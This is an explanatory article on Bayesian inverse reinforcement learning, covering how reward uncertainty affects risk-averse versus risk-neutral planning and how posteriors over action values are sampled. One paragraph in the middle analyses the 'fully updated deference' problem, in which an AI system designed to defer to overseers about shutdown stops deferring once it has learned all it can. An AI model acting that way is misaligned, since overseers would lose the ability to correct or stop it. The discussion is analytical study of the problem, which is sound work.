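# Deriving risk-averse policies from a posterior over action values

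## Background: rewards, action values and what an agent can be unsure of

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts step by step to collect a numerical reward. A risk-averse policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives up some average performance for better results in bad cases. The main bad cases considered here come from not knowing which reward is the right one. An agent's designers may have several candidate rewards that all fit what they have seen people do. They can have the agent keep a probability distribution over all the candidates, compute how good each action would be under each one, and choose an action that does acceptably even if one of the worse possibilities is true.

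### Markov decision processes and action values

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes an off-road navigation system for a wheeled robot. The system maps a square of ground around the robot, 100 metres on a side, divided into 40-centimetre cells. Each cell has a cost and a speed limit, and the planner looks for the path that minimises the sum of cell costs plus a term for the remaining distance. A cost is a reward with its sign flipped, so the robot is in effect maximising a reward.

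The usual model of such a controller is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (here, where the robot is), a set of actions (which way to drive), a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

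The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One policy can produce different returns on different runs because chance events, such as wheels slipping or ground giving way, affect the outcome. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) therefore treat the return as a random variable and the value of a state as the average return from that state.

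The action value, or Q-value, attaches that average to a single decision. Qπ(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the same quantity when the policy followed afterwards is the best one available. An agent that knows Q* needs nothing else to act well, since in every state it can take the action with the highest number. The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties each of them to those one step later:

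Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q*(s′, a′)

The sum runs over possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there.

Suppose the robot stands at a fork. Straight ahead lies a single cell of tall grass with the goal just behind it. To the left, a gravel track of two cells leads round the grass to the same goal. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the run, entering the grass earns −2, each gravel cell earns −1, and γ is 0.9. Working backwards, driving on from the grass has the value 10, so

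Q*(fork, straight) = −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.0

The track takes one more step than driving straight. The value is 10 from the second gravel cell, −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 from the first, and −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 from the fork. Driving straight is better by 0.8.

An action value depends on the policy followed afterwards and is an average over possible outcomes. If the policy then parked the robot in the grass for good, the action value of driving straight would be −2 instead of 7.0, even though the immediate reward is the same. If the robot bogged down for good on one crossing in ten, earning nothing further, the average in the Bellman equation would give −2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10) = 6.1, just below the value of taking the track.

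### Why the reward is often unknown

The −2 for grass was an assumption, and the decision depends on it. In the version without bogging, the robot should drive straight if entering the grass earns more than −2.8 and take the track if it earns less. Triest and colleagues note that the right penalty depends on what the robot can do and what its operator prefers as well as on the environment, and that hand-made rules based on shape alone tend to mistake tall but yielding vegetation for an obstacle. The reward is even harder to specify for other tasks. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an older observation that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what reward would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg.

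One way around this is to infer the reward from the behaviour of someone competent at the task, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. It can work at large scale. Rawat and Rust cite a route-preference model for Google Maps, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved route quality by 16–24%. But the evidence about the reward is indirect, because a log of expert behaviour contains states, actions and next states but no rewards (Kang, 2026, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*).

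Such a log also covers only some of the states. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) tests its inference method on grids of 64 states with five demonstrations of five steps each, which reach at most 25 states. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) illustrates the same difficulty with a grid that has two kinds of terrain, one mildly and one strongly penalised. Two demonstrations leave the relative penalties unclear, but two more are enough for the robot to be confident that its policy is close to the best.

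More data of the same kind does not always help, because a demonstrator who always acts optimally may never enter some regions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the reward in those regions could then have almost any value that does not make entering them attractive.

Even complete knowledge of the behaviour leaves several rewards standing. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists the simplest cases. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it "explains" anything. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy as it was. (For a demonstrator who makes mistakes the scale is less free, because larger differences in value ought to produce fewer mistakes.)

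A subtler ambiguity about the rewards remains even when the demonstrator's mistakes are informative. If entering the grass at the fork earned −6.5 instead of −2, and driving on to the goal earned 15 instead of 10, the action value of driving straight would still be −6.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 7.0. An observer at the fork would see the same behaviour from a driver who minds the grass a little and from one who minds it a great deal but gets more reward for driving on to the goal.

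This trick is a case of potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and replaces r(s, a) with r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)], where E is the average over next states. In the example, Φ is 5 in the grass and 0 elsewhere. Every action value in state s goes up by the same Φ(s), so the differences between actions in that state stay the same. Kang gives a short proof for a version of the Bellman equation that uses a smoothed maximum instead of the ordinary one. Skalse and colleagues showed that the behaviour of a noisily rational demonstrator determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes that redistribute reward among the possible next states while keeping its average the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a result of this kind to continuous states and actions.

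In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) measure the gap by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The demonstrator's action probabilities must sum to one in each state, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n of the reward's numbers free. For a map of 62,500 cells (the size of the one in *TravSUITE*) and eight directions of travel, the reward has 500,000 unknowns, and the action probabilities supply 437,500 independent numbers.

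How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues point out that it is harmless when all the remaining rewards lead to the same outcome, and shaped rewards lead to the same best policy as long as the environment stays fixed. If the problem changes, their best policies can differ. With a discount factor of 0.4 instead of 0.9, the original reward gives 2.0 for driving straight and 0.2 for the track, while the shifted one gives −0.5 for driving straight, which makes the track the better choice. This effect can also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues proved, for one standard model of noisy choice, that observing a demonstrator under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, is enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

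### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Since the evidence leaves more than one reward possible, Bayesian inference assigns each one a probability. It starts from a prior, the probability of each candidate reward before any demonstrations. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if a given candidate were the true reward. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the evidence.

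The likelihood requires a model of the demonstrator. Bajgar and colleagues use the standard one, in which a person in state s picks action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the person prefers higher-value actions. At β = 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, they almost always pick the best action.

Suppose the reward for grass is either −2 or −6, each with prior probability one half, and let β = 1. The track is worth 6.2 either way. Driving straight is worth 7.0 if the grass reward is −2 and 3.0 if it is −6. A driver at the fork takes the track. The probability of that choice is 1/(1 + exp(0.8)) = 0.31 if the grass reward is −2 and 1/(1 + exp(−3.2)) = 0.96 if it is −6. The posterior probability that the reward is −6 is therefore 0.96/(0.96 + 0.31), or about 76%. A second driver making the same choice would raise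 it to 91%.

The strength of the conclusion depends on the assumed β. With β = 3, a single trip along the track makes a high grass penalty 92% probable, because a more careful driver would rarely take the detour if the penalty were low. The strength also depends on which route the driver takes. At β = 1, one detour makes a high penalty 76% probable, while one drive through the grass would have made a low penalty 95% probable. The drive is stronger evidence because taking the detour loses little reward if the penalty is low, whereas driving through the grass loses a lot if it is high.

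Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping give every demonstration the same likelihood, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities is the same as in the prior. Bayesian inference from the drivers' demonstrations therefore cannot resolve the ambiguity described in the previous section.

### A posterior over action values as a table of samples

With two candidates the posterior is a pair of numbers. In realistic problems the candidates form a continuum, usually with no formula for the posterior, and the practical substitute is a set of rewards drawn at random from it, so that more probable rewards turn up more often. (How to draw them is a subject of its own.) For each sampled reward one can solve the Bellman equation and write down the resulting optimal action values. Five such samples for the fork, with the gravel now uncertain as well, might look like this:

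| Sample | Entering the grass | Each gravel cell | Q*(fork, straight) | Q*(fork, track) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2 | −6 | −1 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | −5 | −2 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 4 | −8 | −2 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 5 | −3 | −2 | 6.0 | 4.3 |

The last two columns are the posterior over action values. A real table has many more rows. Bajgar and colleagues drew 5,000 reward samples per grid for their reference posterior. They also warn that solving the decision problem again for each sampled reward takes a great deal of computation and does not scale to larger environments.

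Each column shows the spread of one action's value, which runs from 1.0 to 7.0 for driving straight. Each row compares the two actions under a single reward, and the track is better in three of the five rows, once by only 0.3. The values in a row have to be kept together because a change in the reward can move both. If the goal were worth 20 in some sample instead of 10, the value of driving straight would rise by 9 and that of the track by 8.1, so the difference between them would change by only 0.9. Separate error bars for the two actions would hide this, and Bajgar and colleagues explicitly model the correlations between action values for this kind of reason.

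Each entry in the table is an average over slips and other accidents, so the spread down a column comes entirely from uncertainty about the reward. Reward uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more evidence can reduce. For example, if the robot's designers do not know whether the penalty for grass is 2 or 6, watching the expert drive more would help them find out. Chance risk is the variation in outcomes that remains when the reward and the dynamics are known exactly. For example, the robot may get stuck on one grass crossing in ten, with no way to predict which one.

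## When uncertainty about the reward changes the best policy, and when it does not

The five sampled rewards in the table above assign very different values to the grass. If the robot's only goal is the best average result, and it will learn nothing more before it acts, it should ignore this spread and treat the average of the sampled rewards as the true reward, even though caution may seem natural. The spread matters when the robot can learn more before it acts, or when its designers want more from it than a good average result.

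### Why a risk-neutral agent needs only the mean reward

Take any fixed policy π. Its occupancy dπ(s, a) is the average number of times it takes action a in state s, with later times discounted by γ. The expected return under a reward r is the sum of occupancy times reward over all states and actions:

J(π, r) = Σ dπ(s, a) r(s, a)

The occupancies depend on the policy and the dynamics, but not on the reward. For a fixed policy the return is therefore a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, and the average of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the averages. Writing E for the average over the posterior and r̄ for the mean reward E[r],

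E[J(π, r)] = Σ dπ(s, a) E[r(s, a)] = J(π, r̄)

A policy's average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward, r̄. This holds for every policy, so the policy with the highest average return is the optimal policy for r̄.

We can check this with the table of samples, where the mean rewards are −4.8 for the grass and −1.6 for each gravel cell. Under those rewards, driving straight is worth −4.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 4.2 and the track is worth −1.6 + 0.9 × (−1.6 + 0.9 × 10) = 5.06. These values match the averages of the last two columns. The robot takes the track, just as it would if its designers were certain that the rewards were −4.8 and −1.6.

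Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved the result and drew the practical conclusion that one can solve a single ordinary decision problem instead of a difficult optimisation over the whole posterior. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same argument for regret, the shortfall from the best return attainable under the true reward. That best return does not depend on which policy the agent picks, so minimising average regret and maximising average return come to the same thing. (Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem for a whole family of ways of combining the losses in different states. The proof works for the plain sum. If the rule squares the losses first, the linearity is gone and the spread can matter again.)

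*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the proof to continuous states and actions and builds on it with a method that trains a neural network to predict rewards from behaviour. The network learns from tasks with known rewards by minimising squared error. With enough data, its predictions approach the posterior mean, even though the method never computes a posterior, so a policy optimal for those predictions approaches the best possible average return. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, the network inferred rewards from gestures that reached towards the goal without picking anything up. Policies trained on those rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true reward.

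Planning with the mean reward differs from planning with the most probable reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a physician with three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A brings a partial cure, worth 90. One of B and C brings a complete cure, worth 100, and the other kills the patient, worth −100, but the physician cannot tell which is which. B and C each have an expected value of 0, so a risk-neutral physician prescribes A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug. A risk-neutral agent can thus act very cautiously when the possible losses are large enough to pull down the mean, but it ignores every other feature of the distribution.

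### What changes when the agent can learn

Suppose a robot must choose between a shortcut and a detour. The shortcut's reward is uncertain. It is 10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. The detour's reward is 4 for certain. The shortcut's mean reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so a risk-neutral robot takes it. It would also take the shortcut if the reward were 5 for certain, or if it were equally likely to be 1,005 or −995.

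The robot could also ask someone who knows the ground, which reduces its reward by 0.5. With probability 0.9 the answer is good and the robot takes the shortcut for 10. Otherwise it takes the detour for 4. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 0.5 = 8.9, compared with 5 without asking, so asking would be worthwhile for any deduction below 4.4. If the informant is wrong one time in ten, the average is still 7.9 after the 0.5 deduction.

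The robot is still risk-neutral here, and the result is consistent with the proof, which covered only policies whose occupancies do not depend on the reward. Once the robot acts on an answer, how often it crosses the ground depends on the reward for crossing it, so the average of their product no longer equals the product of their averages. Asking helps only because the answer can change the robot's route. If the bad case were worth 4.5 instead of −40, the robot would take the shortcut whatever the answer, and asking would reduce its return by 0.5.

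The same effect can make the average of optimal action values over a posterior too high. Suppose the robot is one step short of the choice. For each sampled reward, Q* is the value of choosing correctly for that reward, which yields 10 in one case and 4 in the other. The average is 9.4 before discounting, but a robot that learns nothing more about the reward before choosing gets only 5.

In Van Roy's (2025) retelling of the King Midas story in *Reward Learning*, a genie aware of its uncertainty about the king's wishes could have asked, before doing much damage, whether he really wanted his food to turn to gold too. An agent that maximises its average return has this incentive to ask without a special rule for caution.

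The incentive lasts only while there is something to learn. *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this point against a proposal for keeping AI systems willing to accept shutdown. The proposal would leave a system uncertain about its own utility function so that it defers to people who know more about that function. But the system would do better by learning what those people know and then acting on it alone. When no further observation can help, the system averages over the remaining uncertainty and behaves as if it had one fixed utility function. In the shortcut example, suppose the robot has asked every useful question and still gives the bad case a probability of 0.05. The mean is 7.5, so the robot drives on and has no reason to consult anyone.

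### What changes when the agent is risk-averse

Bajgar and colleagues illustrate the other case with a small gridworld in which the reward of one tile is unknown. This tile is in the middle of the right column, and the run ends in the top right corner. The learner's prior for the unknown tile is normal, with mean −1 and standard deviation 10. Its priors for the other tiles are centred on their true rewards with a standard deviation of 0.1, so those rewards are known almost exactly. Moves always succeed, γ is 0.8 and β is 1. The learner is given one expert demonstration, which is consistent with the optimal route from the bottom right corner going either up through the unknown tile or left and around it.

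With the mean reward from the resulting posterior, going up has an action value of 8.0 and going left has 5.2, so the agent cuts through the unknown tile. Bajgar and colleagues then replace the mean reward with the mean minus two standard deviations and solve the problem again. The value of going up drops to 2.7, and the agent goes around the tile.

The designers subtract the penalty from the reward before planning, not from the finished action values. The drop of 5.3 implies a standard deviation of roughly 3 for the unknown tile after the demonstration, far below the prior's 10. The penalty on each known tile is about 0.2. At γ = 0.8 these penalties total at most 1.0, so going left is still worth at least 4.2. With a penalty of one standard deviation, the upward move would have been worth about 5.3 and would still have been the better choice. The route therefore depends on how many standard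 deviations the designers subtract, as well as on the evidence.

The shortcut example is much more sensitive. Its standard deviation is 15, because the rare bad case lies 45 below the mean. Subtracting even a tenth of the standard deviation from the mean of 5 leaves 3.5, which is less than the detour's 4.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses risk-averse planning because maximising the expected reward reduces to planning with the mean reward, which would discard the uncertainty the method had inferred. In the paper's simulations, a designer writes a reward for dirt, grass and a target, and the robot later meets lava, which covers 5% of the test maps. The method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. Since the training map contained no lava, that evidence left the intended reward for lava undetermined. A robot that took the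 written reward literally could drive through the lava. A robot that planned for the worst of a set of sampled rewards avoided lava reliably when its sensors could identify each type of terrain, but did less well when a classifier had first sorted the lava into familiar types. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if the designer had not mentioned it.

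Learning can also reduce the effect of risk aversion on an agent's behavior. In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) ran agents that were uncertain about both rewards and dynamics in a gridworld, about 100 times for each setting. The risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, with a minor difference in the number of falls. The agents kept observing the environment, which reduced their uncertainty and therefore the difference between the two ways of planning.

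### The objection from expected utility theory

Many decision theorists would say that a designer who subtracts standard deviations from a reward is making a mistake. Their argument has four premises.

1. Rational choices satisfy certain consistency conditions.
2. An agent whose choices satisfy them chooses as if it were maximising the average of some utility function.
3. The return is that utility.
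4. Uncertainty about the reward counts in the same way as any other uncertainty.

It follows that the agent should maximise its average return over the posterior, which means planning with the mean reward.

One of the conditions behind the first premise is the sure-thing principle. If an agent cannot influence whether an event happens, and ought to choose the same option whether it happens or not, then it ought to choose that option before finding out. Common forms of risk aversion break this rule. Consider a robot that ranks options by the average over their worst 60% of cases. On that measure the shortcut scores (−4 + 5)/0.6 = 1.7, so the robot prefers the detour at 4. Now suppose there is an even chance that a colleague has already done the job, in which case the outcome is worth 100 whichever way the robot goes. Before finding out, the robot scores the shortcut at 20.8 and the detour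 at 20.0, so it plans to take the shortcut. If it hears that the job still needs doing, it switches to the detour. If the colleague has done the job, the route makes no difference. (Adding 0.1 to the detour in that case makes the detour better either way, and the robot still plans to take the shortcut.)

The second premise is a mathematical theorem, and it explains why the third leaves so little room for extra caution. Utilities in this theory are whatever numbers make the agent's choices match the ranking of options by average utility, not amounts of something good that the agent might want to be careful with. They therefore already include its attitude to risk. A designer who prefers the detour in the shortcut example should conclude that the bad case is worth less than −50, not that −40 needs a further penalty.

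### Replies that call for a better posterior or a better model

One reply is that the extremes of a posterior are its least reliable part, and the shortcut example depends on them. If the probability of the bad case is 0.12 instead of 0.10, the shortcut's mean falls to 4 and it loses its advantage. But a designer who suspects that 0.10 is too low should raise it. Being unsure whether the probability is 0.08 or 0.12, with each equally likely, doesn't change the shortcut's mean, because the average probability is still 0.10.

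Bajgar and colleagues provide some evidence on whether caution can compensate for a poor posterior. On 100 random grids, they compared policies that were optimal for the mean reward with cautious ones that maximised the average over the worst 10% of the posterior. The posteriors came from ValueWalk, a slow sampling method that served as the reference; QVIRL, their own faster approximation; and AVRIL, an older approximation that was badly overconfident. A score of 0 is the return of a random policy, and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. For every policy, they measured the worst 10% on the reference posterior.

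| Posterior used for planning | True return, mean reward | True return, cautious | Worst 10%, mean reward | Worst 10%, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 75.4 | 75.8 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 70.8 | 66.9 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | −22.2 | 36.7 | −86.3 | 14.0 |

With the two good posteriors, caution made little difference to the true return, given standard errors of about 2 points. With the bad one, it turned a policy worse than random into a usable one. That supports caution as a safety margin, but the return was still only about half of what the better posteriors achieved without caution. Caution also depends on the tails of the posterior, which are the part in doubt. QVIRL's cautious policy scored 49.7 in the worst 10%, against 62.1 for ValueWalk's, and Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL captures the tails less well than the mean. QVIRL's cautious policy also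 averaged 16.8 points less over the reference posterior than planning for its mean reward, and scored only 0.7 points more in the worst 10%.

Another reply is that the true reward may not be among the hypotheses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their method can work well only if the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For instance, if the robot described terrain by its colour values, probably no reward in their linear family would fit. *Supervised Reward Inference* reports a related problem. When the training data missed regions that a policy might explore, the network sometimes predicted rewards that the policy could exploit without doing the task.

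Risk aversion helps only if the posterior is wide where it is wrong. If the posterior is narrow around the wrong reward, a risk-averse agent has little uncertainty to avoid, and even the worst reward it considers may penalize an outcome much less than the true reward does. Designers can address this by including a wider set of hypotheses or by choosing a prior that reflects their beliefs about unfamiliar terrain. If they think such terrain is more often harmful than useful, they can give its reward a negative prior mean, and a risk-neutral agent will then avoid it too.

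A third difficulty is that the mean reward depends on the scale of each hypothesis's rewards. Doubling every reward in one hypothesis leaves its best policy unchanged but doubles its contribution to the average. If the bad case in the shortcut example assigned −80 to the shortcut and 8 to the detour, instead of −40 and 4, the means would be 1.0 and 4.4 and the robot would take the detour. The demonstrator's mistakes can determine the scale, but only given an assumed β. Sensitivity to scale is a serious problem for planning with the mean reward, but it does not justify risk aversion, because every measure of risk uses the same questionable numbers.

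Philosophers face the same problem when they are unsure which moral theory is true. One chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) draws on a paper about maximising expected "choice-worthiness", the strength of the reasons for an option. The next chapter draws on a paper that treats the theories as voters. Voting needs no common scale, but it doesn't account for how much is at stake. In the shortcut example, the shortcut gets nine tenths of the votes no matter how bad the bad case is.

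Irreversible losses are a good reason for caution, but a risk-neutral agent can account for them by planning further ahead. Suppose the robot will make the trip four times, with no discounting, and will learn what the ground is worth after the first trip, whichever route it takes. If the robot would survive a bad crossing, each later trip is worth 9.4 on average after either first route, so the shortcut keeps its lead of 1. If a bad crossing would wreck the robot, it would also lose the later trips. Starting with the shortcut is then worth 5 + 3 × 0.9 × 10 = 32.0, and starting with the detour is worth 4 + 3 × 9.4 = 32.2. A robot that maximises only the average total reward therefore takes the detour first and waits for the information.

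### Replies that justify risk aversion itself

The third premise, that the return is already a utility, is easier to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an outcome twice as good by some independent measure need not have twice the utility. If the return counts money, deliveries or minutes saved, the utility curve can flatten as the return grows. An agent that maximises average utility is then risk-averse about the return and still meets all the consistency conditions. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value resources this way, so that they would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. One of its example curves is u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars. If we apply this gentle curve to the shortcut example, with the return in place of wealth, the shortcut is as good as a certain return of 3.7,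 just below the detour.

A curved utility also gives a reason to fear a wrong reward more than ordinary accidents. Over 100 trips, if the reward is known and each shortcut has an independent one-in-ten chance of an accident worth −40, the good and bad trips largely cancel out. Under the same utility, the 100 shortcuts together are as good as a certain 371. If the reward is uncertain, the robot is either right on all 100 trips or wrong on all 100. That gamble is as bad as a certain loss of about 3,770, while 100 detours bring 400.

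Eriksson and Dimitrakakis treat the two risks differently even for a single trip. They apply the curve to the return expected under each hypothesis, so only disagreement between hypotheses counts against a policy. The shortcut would still be worth 5 with a known one-in-ten chance of an accident, but only 3.7 with a one-in-ten doubt about the reward. Standard expected utility theory does not allow this difference, because the outcomes and probabilities are the same in both cases. Their rule therefore contradicts the fourth premise. Other theories allow risk aversion that no curve can express, usually by giving up the sure-thing principle, and anyone who adopts one has to accept reversals like that of the robot with the absent colleague.

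The source of the reward determines how far the third premise fails. An engineer may well write a reward in minutes or dollars, but a reward inferred from demonstrations is closer to a utility, because the usual model of the demonstrator assumes choices based on Q*, which already averages over chance outcomes. The fitted rewards are those whose averages best explain the driver's choices, including any reluctance to take chances. But a driver who knows how bad it is to drive on the grass never has to gamble on which reward is right, so the demonstrations contain no evidence about how cautious the robot should be when it is uncertain about the reward.

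## Obtaining a posterior over action values

The examples so far took the posterior as given. Computing one is difficult because the prior and the evidence concern different quantities. Designers state their prior beliefs about rewards, while the probability of a demonstrated action depends on action values. Computing action values from a reward requires solving a planning problem, which takes a lot of computation, as noted earlier. The methods in this section differ mainly in how they avoid that computation and in what is lost by avoiding it.

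### The demonstrator model

The model introduced earlier makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). For a whole set of demonstrations, the likelihood of a reward r is the product of these probabilities over all the demonstrated choices:

p(demonstrations | r) = Π exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′))

The sum is over the actions a′ available in state s, and Q* is computed under r. The full product also includes the state transition probabilities, but these are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel when the posterior is normalized.

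Multiplying the probabilities requires assumptions about the demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward, is not exploring, and follows a policy that does not change over time. A driver who took the gravel track out of curiosity would break these assumptions, and the detour would count as evidence against the grass. The value of β is another assumption. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) treats it as known and describes this as usual in the field.

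To see a demonstration with more than one choice, return to the fork and add an option. In the first gravel cell, the driver can stay on the track, which is worth 8.0, or cut across the grass to the goal. Cutting across is worth as much as driving straight from the fork: 7.0 if the grass reward is −2, and 3.0 if it is −6. The driver takes the track at the fork and then stays on it. With β = 1, the probabilities are:

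| Grass reward | Takes the track at the fork | Stays on the track | Both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| −6 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

If the two rewards were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of −6 is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.23), or about 81%. The choice at the fork had already raised it to 76%. Staying on the track adds little evidence because it is the better choice under both rewards.

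The prior can encode knowledge about the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably have negligible rewards, and a prior with peaks at both extremes when a few goal states have much higher rewards than the rest. For adventure games, they used a prior that correlates the rewards of similar states because, for example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure behind it.

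### PolicyWalk: proposing rewards

Ramachandran and Amir draw their sample of rewards with an algorithm called PolicyWalk. It takes a random walk through a grid of possible rewards, arranged so that the share of time it spends at each one approaches the posterior probability. This is an example of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It works as follows:

1. Pick a random reward and solve the planning problem for it.
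2. Pick one of the neighbouring rewards on the grid as a proposal.
3. Compute the action values of the current policy under the proposed reward. If some action is now worth more than the one the policy takes, update the policy until it is optimal again.
4. Multiply the prior by the likelihood for the proposed reward and divide by the same product for the current one. Move if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, or stay put.
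5. Record the current reward and return to step 2.

If −2 and −6 were the only rewards on the grid, the walk would always accept a move from −2 to −6, and would accept a move back with probability 0.23/0.95 = 0.24. In the long run it would spend 1/(1 + 0.24) of its time at −6, which is the 81% found above. The algorithm only uses ratios, so the constant that makes the posterior sum to one doesn't have to be computed.

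Step 3 saves computation when the best policy stays the same, because action values are then a linear function of the rewards and quick to update. For example, the track remains the best route when the reward moves from −6 to −7. Moving it from −2 to −6 changes the best action at the fork, so the algorithm must replan. Ramachandran and Amir expect the new policy to differ only slightly from the old one, so a few rounds of improvement should be enough.

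They also proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs to get close to the posterior grows with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They note that the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards, but if β stays fixed, a demonstrator with tiny rewards acts almost at random. The guarantee therefore covers cases where each demonstrated choice contains little information.

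In larger problems, planning takes too long. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) note in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that training a deep network to estimate action values for one reward can take hours, and a sampler would have to repeat this thousands of times.

### ValueWalk: proposing action values

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the calculation. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes a set of optimal action values and works out which reward they belong to. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives that reward directly:

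R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE[max Q*(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over next states s′. Suppose the proposed value is 3.0 for driving straight at the fork and 10 for driving on from the grass. The reward for entering the grass is then 3.0 − 0.9 × 10 = −6. If the proposed values are also 6.2 for taking the track and 8.0 for the best action in the first gravel cell, the reward for entering that cell is 6.2 − 0.9 × 8.0 = −1. Once the next state's value is known, each reward can be found with one subtraction, without solving a planning problem.

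The algorithm then computes the likelihood from the proposed action values and the prior probability from the recovered rewards. It multiplies the two and accepts or rejects the proposal much as PolicyWalk does. Every accepted set of action values comes with its reward, so the output is the kind of table shown in the background section.

The prior needs a correction because a range of action values can correspond to a wider or narrower range of rewards. If an action always returns to the same state and γ is 0.9, then R = Q − 0.9Q = 0.1Q. A range of 10 in the action value then covers a range of only 1 in the reward, so the prior density must be multiplied by 0.1. In general, the factor is the determinant of I − γP, where I is the identity matrix and P contains the probabilities of moving from each state-action pair to the next under the best policy. At the fork, the factor is 1 because the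 robot never returns to an earlier state. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out this factor made no significant difference to their samples.

The number of proposed values also has to match the number of unknown rewards. In the example, entering the grass should earn the same reward from the fork as from the gravel, but action values proposed without constraint would usually imply two different rewards. When the reward depends only on the state, ValueWalk therefore proposes one value per state instead of one per action.

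Because the whole calculation is differentiable, ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant rewards that are still plausible. PolicyWalk takes small steps, so each sample closely resembles the last, and many samples together provide only as much information as one independent draw. In the ValueWalk experiments, Bajgar and colleagues measured the time needed to produce the equivalent of one independent draw, called an effective sample. They also tested PolicyWalk with the improved proposals, which shows how much each change contributes.

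| States in the grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

On the largest grid, the better proposals made sampling about 13 times faster, and switching from rewards to action values made it another 24 times faster.

For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the weights of a small neural network that outputs action values, and recovers rewards at a chosen set of states and actions. Designers with a simulator can average over several next states, but those with only recorded trajectories use the one next state that followed, which is exact only when each action has a certain outcome. Sampling every weight limits the network's size. The largest that Bajgar and colleagues used, for landing a simulated spacecraft, had two layers of 24 units.

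### QVIRL: fitting a Gaussian over action values

QVIRL (Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning), which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in August 2026, also works with action values but replaces sampling with variational inference. Variational inference searches a family of distributions with adjustable parameters for the member closest to the posterior. QVIRL uses Gaussians and outputs a mean for every action value and a covariance for every pair.

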